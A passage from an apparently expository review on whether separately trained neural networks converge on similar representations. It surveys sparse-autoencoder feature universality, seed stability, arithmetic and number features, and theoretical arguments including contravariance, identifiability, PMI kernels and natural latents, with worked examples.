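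Feature directions from two models lie in different spaces, so we can't compare them directly. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues gave two models the same text and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They then applied SVCCA and RSA to the paired directions to test whether the features are arranged similarly in the two spaces.

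For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairing gave less than 0.001. Some groups of related features matched well. Features for emotions in two Pythia models had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairing. But features for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance.

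These scores cover only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. The result is good evidence that the models share a core of features with related positions, but little evidence about the other 80%.

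A newer approach trains one dictionary for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared the same features. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated several models' activations into a common space, then trained one autoencoder on them. Given the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as high for a model left out of the autoencoder's training.

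A shared dictionary could hardly replace separate ones with so little loss if the models had nothing in common. But the training itself produces some of the agreement, because Ognev and colleagues rewarded each model's features for reconstructing the other models' activations. They claim only that one can learn a shared dictionary for these models. Descriptions of the features also carried over from one model to another, which is more informative because the features were not directly trained to have the same meaning in every model.

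### Different dictionaries for one network

However, two autoencoders trained on the same network can learn mostly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. They paired the features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 30% of the features were shared for a layer of Llama 3 8B and 42% for a layer of Pythia-160M.

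The language model was the same in each comparison, so differences between networks can't explain this disagreement. If two dictionaries for one network share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between two different networks would not show that the networks differ. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a full list of the features a model "truly" uses.

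The share also depends heavily on how researchers set up the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that the share fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and that an older design without TopK was more stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders at each of three values of k on one layer of Pythia-70M. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2.

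| Network | Features in dictionary | Test for a shared feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | same partner in encoder and decoder, one other run | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | same partner in encoder and decoder, one other run | 42% |
| GPT-2, k = 64 | 16,384 | similar decoder direction in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Pythia-70M, k = 64 | 8,192 | similar decoder direction in both other runs | 64% |
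| Pythia-70M, k = 128 | 8,192 | similar decoder direction in both other runs | 56% |
| Pythia-70M, k = 256 | 8,192 | similar decoder direction in both other runs | 3% |

The last three rows describe the same layer of the same network, so the share can't depend on the network alone. Most features at k = 256 were almost never active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

The amount of training data also affects how many features match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million, although even the smallest sample gave a reconstruction nearly as good as the full one. A dictionary can therefore describe a network's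 activations well even when its individual features are not yet reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features will eventually match under certain conditions, including that the training objective has a single best set of features. The seed experiments cast doubt on whether real networks meet that condition.

More training doesn't fully remove the problem. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 10% of the features reappeared in fewer than 5% of the other runs. This share levelled off at around 8% when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens.

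These unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. Suppose part of a network's activity varies in three dimensions. One autoencoder may learn the three axes as its features, while another learns the direction midway between them. That direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each axis, so it matches none of them, even though it lies in the space they span. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. Features confined to a small shared subspace reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the others reappeared almost every time.

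Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Stable features therefore depend on something the network has learned, although the exact boundary between stable and unstable features depends on the tool used to find them.

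Different networks share many subspaces and a core of features that autoencoders can recover repeatedly. When a feature in one network has no counterpart in another, the second network may lack it, or the autoencoder may have divided the same subspace differently. We can't tell which without first repeating the comparison within one network.

### Shared algorithms for arithmetic

Small arithmetic tasks avoid some of this uncertainty because researchers can work out the network's whole computation. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Networks trained on it often place each number on a circle at an angle proportional to the number, but they don't all compute the sum from these angles in the same way. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms for doing this in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

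The "clock" multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers, which gives the angle of their sum:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

The "pizza" averages the two points instead:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 5 are at 30° and 150°. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 180°, which is 6. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points, which lies at 90°, half the angle of the sum. For 9 + 9, which is also 6, the midpoint is at 270°, so the network has to treat opposite slices of the circle as the same answer. If the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no information. A network can compensate by using several circles that space the numbers differently.

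Small changes in design or initial weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks used several in parallel. This looks like clear evidence against universality, since the networks learned the same task from the same data.

Gavin McCracken and colleagues disagree in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They argue that the clock, the pizza and other solutions are all versions of one abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 4 must be 10. In their account, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, which approximately narrows down the answer, and the network combines several groups to find it.

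Both descriptions can be correct, because the networks share an overall strategy while performing different operations on each circle. But networks need less in common to fit a more abstract description. A shared strategy in this sense isn't enough reason to expect a neuron found in one network to appear in another.

### Numbers in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also learn periodic features for numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a Fourier transform to the vectors that models assign to the numbers 0 to 999, to measure how strongly the vectors repeat at each interval. The transform showed peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 for every model they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and older methods that assign one fixed vector to each word.

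They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10) from the number's vector, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect classification. All the sources in the table had the peaks, but their scores differed greatly.

| Source of the number vectors | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | 78 |
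| word2vec, an older word-vector method | 29 |
| Transformer, with numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | about 0 |
| Transformer, with every number in the text replaced at random | about 0 |
| How often each number occurs in the text, with no network | about 0 |

The last row shows that a model can have the peaks after learning only how often each number appears. Number frequencies follow a regular pattern, so such a model will have the same peaks as one that represents digits.

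Fu and colleagues prove that the peaks are necessary for the classifier to work but not sufficient. Suppose a model represents each number below 1,000 by the single value A × (last digit) + B × (remaining digits). If A = 1 and B = 0.001, all numbers ending in 7 have values near 7 and are easy to separate from those ending in 8. If A = B = 1, then 17 has the value 7 + 1 = 8, the same as the number 8, so the groups overlap. The peak at an interval of 10 is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on the average value for each last digit.

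The researchers also trained transformers only on addition. Models that added numbers of up to nine digits all learned the same peaks and classified last digits almost perfectly. Those that added numbers of up to three digits learned different representations depending on the random starting point and the training procedure. The difference arises because the models split long numbers into blocks of three digits. A model that adds long numbers has to learn that 700 + 600 gives a block of 300 and a carry, which is addition modulo 1,000. Sums of at most 999 fit into one block and never require a carry, so many different solutions work.

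The common intervals also depended on how numbers were written. Training on addition in base 15 produced features for intervals of 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16 produced no such features. So even where the convergence is real, the features that models share reflect our notation.

### The same output from different internal structures

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that behave the same way. Each network draws a single picture by calculating the colour at every position. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other set with gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

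The networks produced nearly the same outputs but had different internal structures. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one connection could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest intact. Changing a connection in the trained network tended to distort unrelated parts of the picture together. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation, in which the network splits one property across several unconnected parts and mixes properties that should be independent.

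Matching behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee matching features. But each of these small networks had to produce only one picture, so little in the task favoured a reusable feature for mouths. The comparison also involves two very different ways of finding a network. It doesn't show that two large networks trained by gradient descent on varied data would differ in the same way.

### Do researchers notice only the features they recognise?

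One objection to feature universality is that researchers tend to report the features they already have names for. They can easily recognise edge and curve detectors, but may set aside a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If neurons of this mixed kind differ between networks, the reported features will make the networks look more alike than they are.

The autoencoder studies give this objection some support. Lan and colleagues required paired features to have a keyword in common, which favours features with a clear meaning. A convincing description is also weak evidence that a feature is universal. One of Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature's description predicted its activity well, but the second autoencoder had no matching feature. Gerasimov and colleagues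 even obtained high-scoring descriptions for features of the GPT-2 with random weights.

The objection is weaker against automatic matching, because a rule based on correlations can pair two neurons even if no one can say what they respond to. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons first and then tested whether the matched neurons had a clear meaning. They also counted the neurons that failed to match, which make up a larger share in the largest models than in the small ones.

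## Why would separately trained networks arrive at similar representations?

An explanation of convergence should account for what networks share, such as broad neighbourhoods and a core of features. It should not predict agreement that researchers haven't found, such as agreement on exact distances. Huh and colleagues give an informal argument based on how training works and a mathematical one based on which events occur together. Other researchers have proved that networks must agree under certain conditions, some much closer to real training than others.

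### Many tasks, large networks and simple solutions

Training looks for a function f that minimises the average loss on the data plus a penalty for complexity:

f* = argmin over f in F of (average loss of f + penalty on f)

Here F is the set of functions that a network of the chosen design and size can compute. Huh and colleagues argue that the loss, the set F and the preference for simplicity all push networks towards the same representation.

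According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, the more tasks a network's training loss covers, the fewer representations the network could learn that would do well on all of them. Fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for any five of them, because a representation that works for all ten must also work for the five. Predicting the next word counts as many tasks, since different texts call for grammar, arithmetic or knowledge of geography.

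But fewer solutions aren't always more similar solutions. Suppose any number x from −1 to 1 solves one task, and only numbers with x² = 1 solve a second. Only −1 and 1 solve both, and they are as far apart as any two solutions to the first task. The argument must also assume that new tasks tend to eliminate the unusual solutions.

Some experiments suggest that networks become more alike when they have to solve harder tasks or more of them. The transformers that Fu and colleagues trained to add nine-digit numbers all learned the same periodic features, while those that added three-digit numbers learned different solutions. *Contravariance Theory* cites a similar result by Huang and colleagues (2025) for recurrent networks, whose internal dynamics became more similar on harder tasks even as their weights became more different. The vision models that solved more benchmark tasks were also more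 alike, but they also differed in training data.

The capacity hypothesis concerns the set F. If there is one best representation, small networks may be unable to compute it and may learn different approximations, while large networks can all learn it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, tested this with pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 to match the top and bottom halves of pictures. As they widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 neurons, the two networks' representations became more similar, as measured by CCA. More training data had the same effect. The representation always had 64 dimensions, so the rise doesn't come from the width effect that inflates CKA. But the networks in each pair had the same design, task and data, so the experiment doesn't show that size would make the representations of very different networks more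 similar.

Larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which might make their representations less alike. Huh and colleagues propose, in their simplicity bias hypothesis, that larger networks converge anyway because the tendency towards simple fits grows stronger with size. Developers often encourage simple fits by penalising large weights or randomly switching off neurons during training, but Huh and colleagues cite several studies in which networks tended towards simple fits even without such measures.

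The simplicity hypothesis is the least well supported of the three, because none of Huh and colleagues' own experiments varies the preference for simplicity. Two solutions may also be equally simple, in which case the preference doesn't favour either. And the simplest solution may be a shortcut, such as recognising coloured digits by their colour instead of their shape, so networks with the same preference could all converge on that. Huh and colleagues link simplicity to reality by supposing that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. Even if they are, the simplest way to sort photographs may have little to do with those laws.

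### Hard tasks and matching neurons

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had already proposed the argument from tasks in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, part 2* (2024). Their contravariance principle is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar. They did not formally define "hard" or "fewer". *Contravariance Theory*, which Yamins wrote with Aran Nayebi, makes the principle precise for networks that alternate linear maps with a simple function applied to each neuron, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

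The theory distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map, possibly with a constant shift, turns one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in one network also matches a neuron in the other, apart from its scale. A neuron counts as used if it is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and the next layer depends on it. For a given network design and layer, a task's difficulty m is the smallest number of used neurons the layer needs for the network to solve the task.

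Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then under some technical conditions

share of matching neurons ≥ m / d

where d is the number of neurons in the earlier layer. If the layer has 100 neurons and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80% must match.

To see why, suppose a neuron in network A computes an object's brightness, x, and the corresponding neuron in network B computes brightness plus size, x + y. After ReLU, A's output bends where x = 0, and B's bends where x + y = 0. A linear map can stretch and combine these outputs but can't move the bends. If the networks still agree up to a linear map at the next layer, their bends must be in the same places, so their neurons must respond to the same properties.

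A second theorem applies to minimal networks, in which, roughly, no neuron repeats what others in its layer already do. For these networks, weak alignment at the last layer is enough to imply strong alignment at every earlier layer compared. There are exceptions, but they would have probability zero if the weights came from a continuous random distribution.

In practice, networks agree only approximately at the last layer. The theorem's approximate version allows for a mismatch e there:

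share of neurons matching with accuracy θ ≥ 1 − e² (L₁L₂…)² / ((1 − θ)² d)

Each L limits how much the mismatch can grow from one layer to the one before it. If L is 2 at each of five steps, the squared mismatch can grow by a factor of 1,024. *Contravariance Theory* doesn't calculate these constants for any real network, so we don't know whether the bound guarantees anything useful in practice.

It is also unclear whether real networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large language models probably use many of their neurons, because adding more keeps improving their predictions. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that very few neurons consistently matched across the GPT-2 models they compared, so those models are probably far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Training also doesn't choose weights at random, so it could in principle favour the exceptions. Yamins and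 Nayebi see no reason to expect this, but leave the question open.

Both theorems concern networks that solve the same task. They could help explain why two image classifiers are alike, but a vision model and a language model have different tasks. Yamins and Nayebi therefore treat the Platonic hypothesis as a separate claim about a much weaker kind of alignment. That claim is still supported mostly by experiments.

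### When equal predictions force equal representations

Two networks will be aligned at the last layer if they make exactly the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues prove this for models that calculate the probability of an output y, given an input x, as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The network's last representation of the input is f(x), an M-dimensional vector, and g(y) is a vector for the output, such as a category or the next token. Many image classifiers have this form, as do BERT and the GPT models.

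Suppose that a second network, with f′ and g′, gives every output the same probability as the first network does, for every input. The proof then has four steps:

1. For any two outputs a and b, the ratio p(a | x) / p(b | x) is the same in both networks. The sum in the denominator cancels.
2. Taking logarithms gives (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x).
3. Repeat this for M pairs of outputs. Write the differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of a matrix L, and those for the second network as the columns of L′. Then Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).
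4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x).

The matrix in the last line is the same for every input, so one linear map turns the first representation into the second. For L and L′ to be invertible, there must be at least M + 1 outputs, and their vectors must vary in all M dimensions. GPT-2 has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions.

The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

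A linear map is still a weaker relation than a shared kernel. If the map stretches one direction by a factor of 100, two networks can make identical predictions but have different nearest neighbours for the same input. The theorem also requires both networks to have the same set of possible outputs, so it doesn't apply to a vision model and a language model.

### When nearly equal predictions are not enough

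Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem's conclusion can fail badly when predictions are only close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two networks' predictions can be arbitrarily close even when no linear map turns one representation into the other. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference in log probability, weighted by the probability the first network assigns to each output.

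For example, suppose that two networks receive the same photograph of a cat and give these probabilities:

| Output | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| dog | 0.00099 | 0.00001 |
| truck | 0.00001 | 0.00099 |

The KL divergence is only 0.0045, because both networks assign almost all the probability to "cat". But network 1 assigns "dog" 99 times the probability of "truck", and network 2 does the reverse. In step 2 of the proof, the left side is therefore log 99, or 4.6, while the right side is −4.6. The representation depends on the ratios between all the outputs, including outputs that hardly affect the quality of the prediction.

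In the construction by Nielsen and colleagues, each network arranges its clusters of inputs around a circle, but the clusters are in a different order in each network. Lengthening the output vectors g(y) makes both networks more certain of the same answers without moving the clusters:

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Similarity of representations (CCA) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
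| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they twice trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional representation. One version placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the CCA between their representations was only 0.55. This case supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem, because the two networks' predictions were not nearly equal (the KL divergence was about 1.1). Two dimensions also leave little room to put every related pair of the ten categories side by side, so the order may be less arbitrary in larger representations.

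Close predictions do guarantee similar representations if the measure of closeness takes unlikely outputs into account. Nielsen and colleagues define such a distance and prove that, under certain conditions, networks whose predictions are within ε of each other have representations that differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation and a difference of 1 means no similarity. This limit is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for 768 dimensions, and their CIFAR-10 networks weren't that close. But in a small artificial task, networks with 256 neurons per layer had closer predictions and more similar representations than networks with 16. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related result for logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. It also proves that a small KL divergence guarantees similar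 representations if no probability falls below a fixed minimum, which rules out the tiny probabilities in the cat example.

These results suggest why equal accuracy is a poor guide to similarity. Two networks may give the same answer for every photograph, but only how they score the other answers shows how they arrange the categories.

### Why contrastive learners converge on PMI

The mathematical argument by Huh and colleagues applies to networks that receive different kinds of input. They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of discrete events. A camera or a writer records each event as an observation, such as a colour or a word. For each kind of observation, events and observations correspond one to one.

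A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Positive pairs occurred close together in the sequence, and negative pairs combine two observations drawn independently. The learner gives each pair a score s, which is the inner product of its two representations, and uses the score to guess whether the pair is positive. We can derive the best scores as follows:

1. Let p be the share of positive pairs. The pair (a, b) turns up as a positive pair with probability p P(a, b), and as a negative pair with probability (1 − p) P(a) P(b).
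2. The usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a positive pair and log(1 + eˢ) for a negative one. The pair's contribution to the average loss is therefore p P(a, b) log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + (1 − p) P(a) P(b) log(1 + eˢ).
3. This is smallest where its derivative with respect to s is zero, which gives eˢ = p P(a, b) / ((1 − p) P(a) P(b)).
4. Taking logarithms gives s = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log[p / (1 − p)].

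The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they do so less often. The second term is a constant, C. Since the score is an inner product, the learner's kernel is

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + C

With another common objective, the learner picks the positive observation from a group. This objective alone allows C to depend on a, but swapping a and b changes neither the inner product nor the PMI, so C must be the same for all observations.

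Now suppose one learner sees images and another reads text. If each image and each word corresponds to exactly one event, two images occur together exactly as often as the matching events do, and so do the two words. The PMI is therefore the same for images, words and events, and the two kernels can differ only by a constant. The constant also cancels when we calculate distances:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2 PMI(a, b)

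Every distance is thus the same for both learners, although they have never received the same kind of input. This result is stronger than that of Roeder and colleagues, in which the representations can differ by any invertible linear map. Their models use separate functions for inputs and outputs, so stretching one can compensate for shrinking the other. Here the same function represents both members of the pair, so this compensation is impossible.

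### Three colours and two words

Suppose that the events are red, orange and blue, each with a probability of 1/3, and that we look at pairs of neighbouring spots in a picture. This table gives the probability of each pair in 24ths:

| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Orange | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 6 |

If neighbouring colours were independent, each pair would have a probability of 1/9. The PMI values, with natural logarithms, are:

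- red and red: log[(5/24) / (1/9)] = log 1.875 = 0.63
- red and orange: log[(2/24) / (1/9)] = log 0.75 = −0.29
- red and blue: log[(1/24) / (1/9)] = log 0.375 = −0.98
- blue and blue: log[(6/24) / (1/9)] = log 2.25 = 0.81

Orange has the same values as red. The derivation also assumes that vectors with the required inner products exist, which depends on C. If the learner receives equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, C = 0. Adding up all nine entries of the kernel would then give the vector red + orange + blue a squared length of −2.4, which is impossible. With eight positive pairs for every three negative ones, C = log(8/3) = 0.98, and these vectors work, apart from rounding:

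- red: (1.27, 0, 0)
- orange: (0.55, 1.14, 0)
- blue: (0, 0, 1.34)

Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist for some C if each event is likely enough to occur near itself and the PMI between different events doesn't vary too much.

A text learner whose language has a word for each colour would end up with the same distances. Now suppose that the language has only one word, "warm", for red and orange. The word has a probability of 2/3, and the pair "warm" and "warm" has a probability of (5 + 5 + 2 + 2)/24 = 14/24. Its PMI is log[(14/24) / (4/9)] = 0.27, which replaces both of the first two values:

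| Pair | PMI from images | PMI from text |
|---|---|---|
| red and red | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| red and orange | −0.29 | 0.27 |
| red and blue | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| blue and blue | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The squared distance between red and orange is 1.83 for the image learner and 0 for the text learner. The squared distance between red and blue changes much less, from 3.40 to 3.04. Both learners place blue far from the other two colours, but only the image learner separates red from orange. More text of this kind or a larger network wouldn't help the text learner separate them, because the text never distinguishes the two.

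The proof therefore depends on the one-to-one assumption, which is false for real images and text. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no picture corresponds to the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They say their argument strictly holds only when every kind of observation contains all the information about the events, and that other cases need a more careful version of the hypothesis.

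The colour example shows the same broad agreement and finer disagreement that researchers have found between vision and language models. But lost information probably isn't the only cause, because much of the gap remained even with very long captions.

The derivation also requires each event to be equally frequent for both learners. Writers tend to mention unusual things and leave out what everyone knows, so yellow bananas may be much rarer in text than in photographs. The two PMI tables would then differ even if the language had a word for every colour and every fruit.

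Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real colours. They calculated the PMI of colours that occur within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 pictures, and measured the distances between 20 colour words in two language models. After rotation and scaling, the pictures and the text gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembled human colour perception. One of the language models was trained to predict missing words, so the similarity isn't limited to contrastive learners. But colours are an unusually favourable case because they have few dimensions and common names.

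### Shared attributes with different weights

The PMI derivation predicts that ideal learners agree on all distances, but real networks agree much better on neighbours. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a model that allows for this difference. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents an object approximately as a sum of vectors for the object's attributes:

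f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of zeros and ones marking which attributes object X has, and it is the same for all networks. M lists the weights a particular network places on each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the network's vectors for the attributes, and η is noise from limited training.

Suppose a cat has the attributes animal, furry, pet and small, a dog has animal, furry, pet and large, and a truck has vehicle, metal, wheeled and large. The attribute vectors are at right angles and there is no noise. Network 1 gives every attribute a weight of 0.5. Network 2 does the same for the truck, but for the cat and the dog it gives "animal" a weight of 0.8 and the other three attributes 0.35 each:

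| Pair | Attributes in common | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| dog and truck | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| cat and truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The similarities between objects have the same order across the networks, but their sizes differ. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when the noise and the overlap between attribute vectors are small, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which objects are neighbours. The guarantee weakens when the attributes' weights vary a lot, because one heavily weighted attribute can outweigh several others.

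They tested several consequences of the model. Sparse autoencoders should recover something close to Z, and the sparse features of vision and language models were often more alike than their original representations. Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the vectors to the same length also consistently increased alignment, which suggests some of the disagreement comes from differences unrelated to the objects. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The pattern fitted an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error.

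The frequency result is good evidence that limited data keeps representations from converging. It is weaker evidence that networks share a single list of attributes, since more examples would reduce random error in almost any statistical model. Bangachev and colleagues assume that Z is the same for every network, so their model explains how agreement on attributes leads to agreement on neighbours, but not why networks would pick out the same attributes.

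Changing the training objective can also change the spacing between similarities without changing their order. In the colour example, a learner could fit the ratio P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) instead of its logarithm, the PMI. Red and red would then have a similarity of 1.88, red and orange 0.75, and red and blue 0.38. Shi and colleagues hypothesise more generally that the training procedure, the objective, the amount of data and the type of model each affect which kinds of agreement recur reliably across training runs.

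Shi and colleagues illustrate the role of the training procedure with a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If we stretch the compressed representation and have the decoder undo the stretching, the reconstruction stays the same. The reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't determine the distances between compressed representations, so whether those distances agree from run to run depends on the training procedure. Their preregistered experiments confirmed the main predictions for their two simple models. But several predictions failed for trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions, so the theory doesn't yet reliably predict what ordinary networks will share.

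### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell start from learners' concepts instead of their kernels. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's, so that anyone who knows the second can work out the first.

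Suppose the observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

For example, suppose a coin comes from one of two factories. One factory's coins land heads 30% of the time, and the other's 70%. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 tosses and X₂ the next 1,000. If we know the factory, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂ (mediation), and either set of tosses alone identifies the factory almost with certainty (redundancy). The factory is therefore very nearly a natural latent. With only one toss in each set, it would still satisfy mediation but not redundancy.

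The theorem is that if one agent's latent Λ satisfies mediation and another agent's latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. The proof uses both conditions. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. By redundancy, we can calculate Λ′ from either one, so Λ′ is independent of itself once we know Λ. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

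The result also holds approximately when the conditions do:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ. The terms on the right measure how far the latents fall short of mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, no conditions more general than these guarantee that one agent can translate another's latent.

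The theorem doesn't imply that natural latents exist, and sometimes they don't. In the colour example, let X₁ and X₂ be the colours of two neighbouring spots. Any colour can appear next to any other, so a variable that we could work out from either spot alone must have the same value for all three colours. A constant can't explain why neighbouring spots tend to match, so it fails mediation. Two contrastive learners would still converge on the same PMI kernel, even though this world contains no exact natural latent. Large patches of a picture might contain an approximate one, such as whether the scene is a sunset.

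Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis includes the further claim that our world contains many such latents. The hypothesis has three parts: that for most physical systems, a small summary captures what matters far away, that many kinds of learner use approximately the same summaries, and that human concepts are among these summaries. For a gas, the summary might be its temperature and pressure, which predict its effect on distant objects without the position of every molecule.

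To apply the theorem to neural networks, we would need to show empirically that the world approximately satisfies the two conditions, that training leads networks to represent the resulting latents, and that the networks' predictions are close enough. Even then, the theorem only guarantees that some function maps one latent to the other. One network might encode temperature on a linear scale and another on a logarithmic one, so they could share a concept while their kernels differed.

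## Could shared data and design explain the agreement?

Agreement between networks is evidence of a structure in the world only to the extent that the networks are independent. Suppose five newspapers report that a bridge has collapsed. If each sent its own reporter, the bridge has almost certainly collapsed, but if all five copied the same news agency, their agreement adds almost nothing to the agency's report. Separately trained networks fall between these cases. They don't copy one another's weights, but many learn from the same web pages and photographs, and their developers choose from a small number of designs.

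### Robustness and Avogadro's number

The French physicist Jean Perrin used independent agreement to argue that molecules exist in *Les Atomes* (1913). If they do, a fixed amount of any substance, now called a mole, must contain a definite number of them, known as Avogadro's number. Perrin listed thirteen ways to calculate it, from phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and the decay of radium. His results ranged from about 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Without molecules, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the colour of the sky and the decay of radium to give nearly the same number.

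The philosopher William Wimsatt gave a general account of such cases in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He calls something robust if we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Each method can go wrong, but methods that work differently are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Hacking's argument about the two microscopes has the same form.

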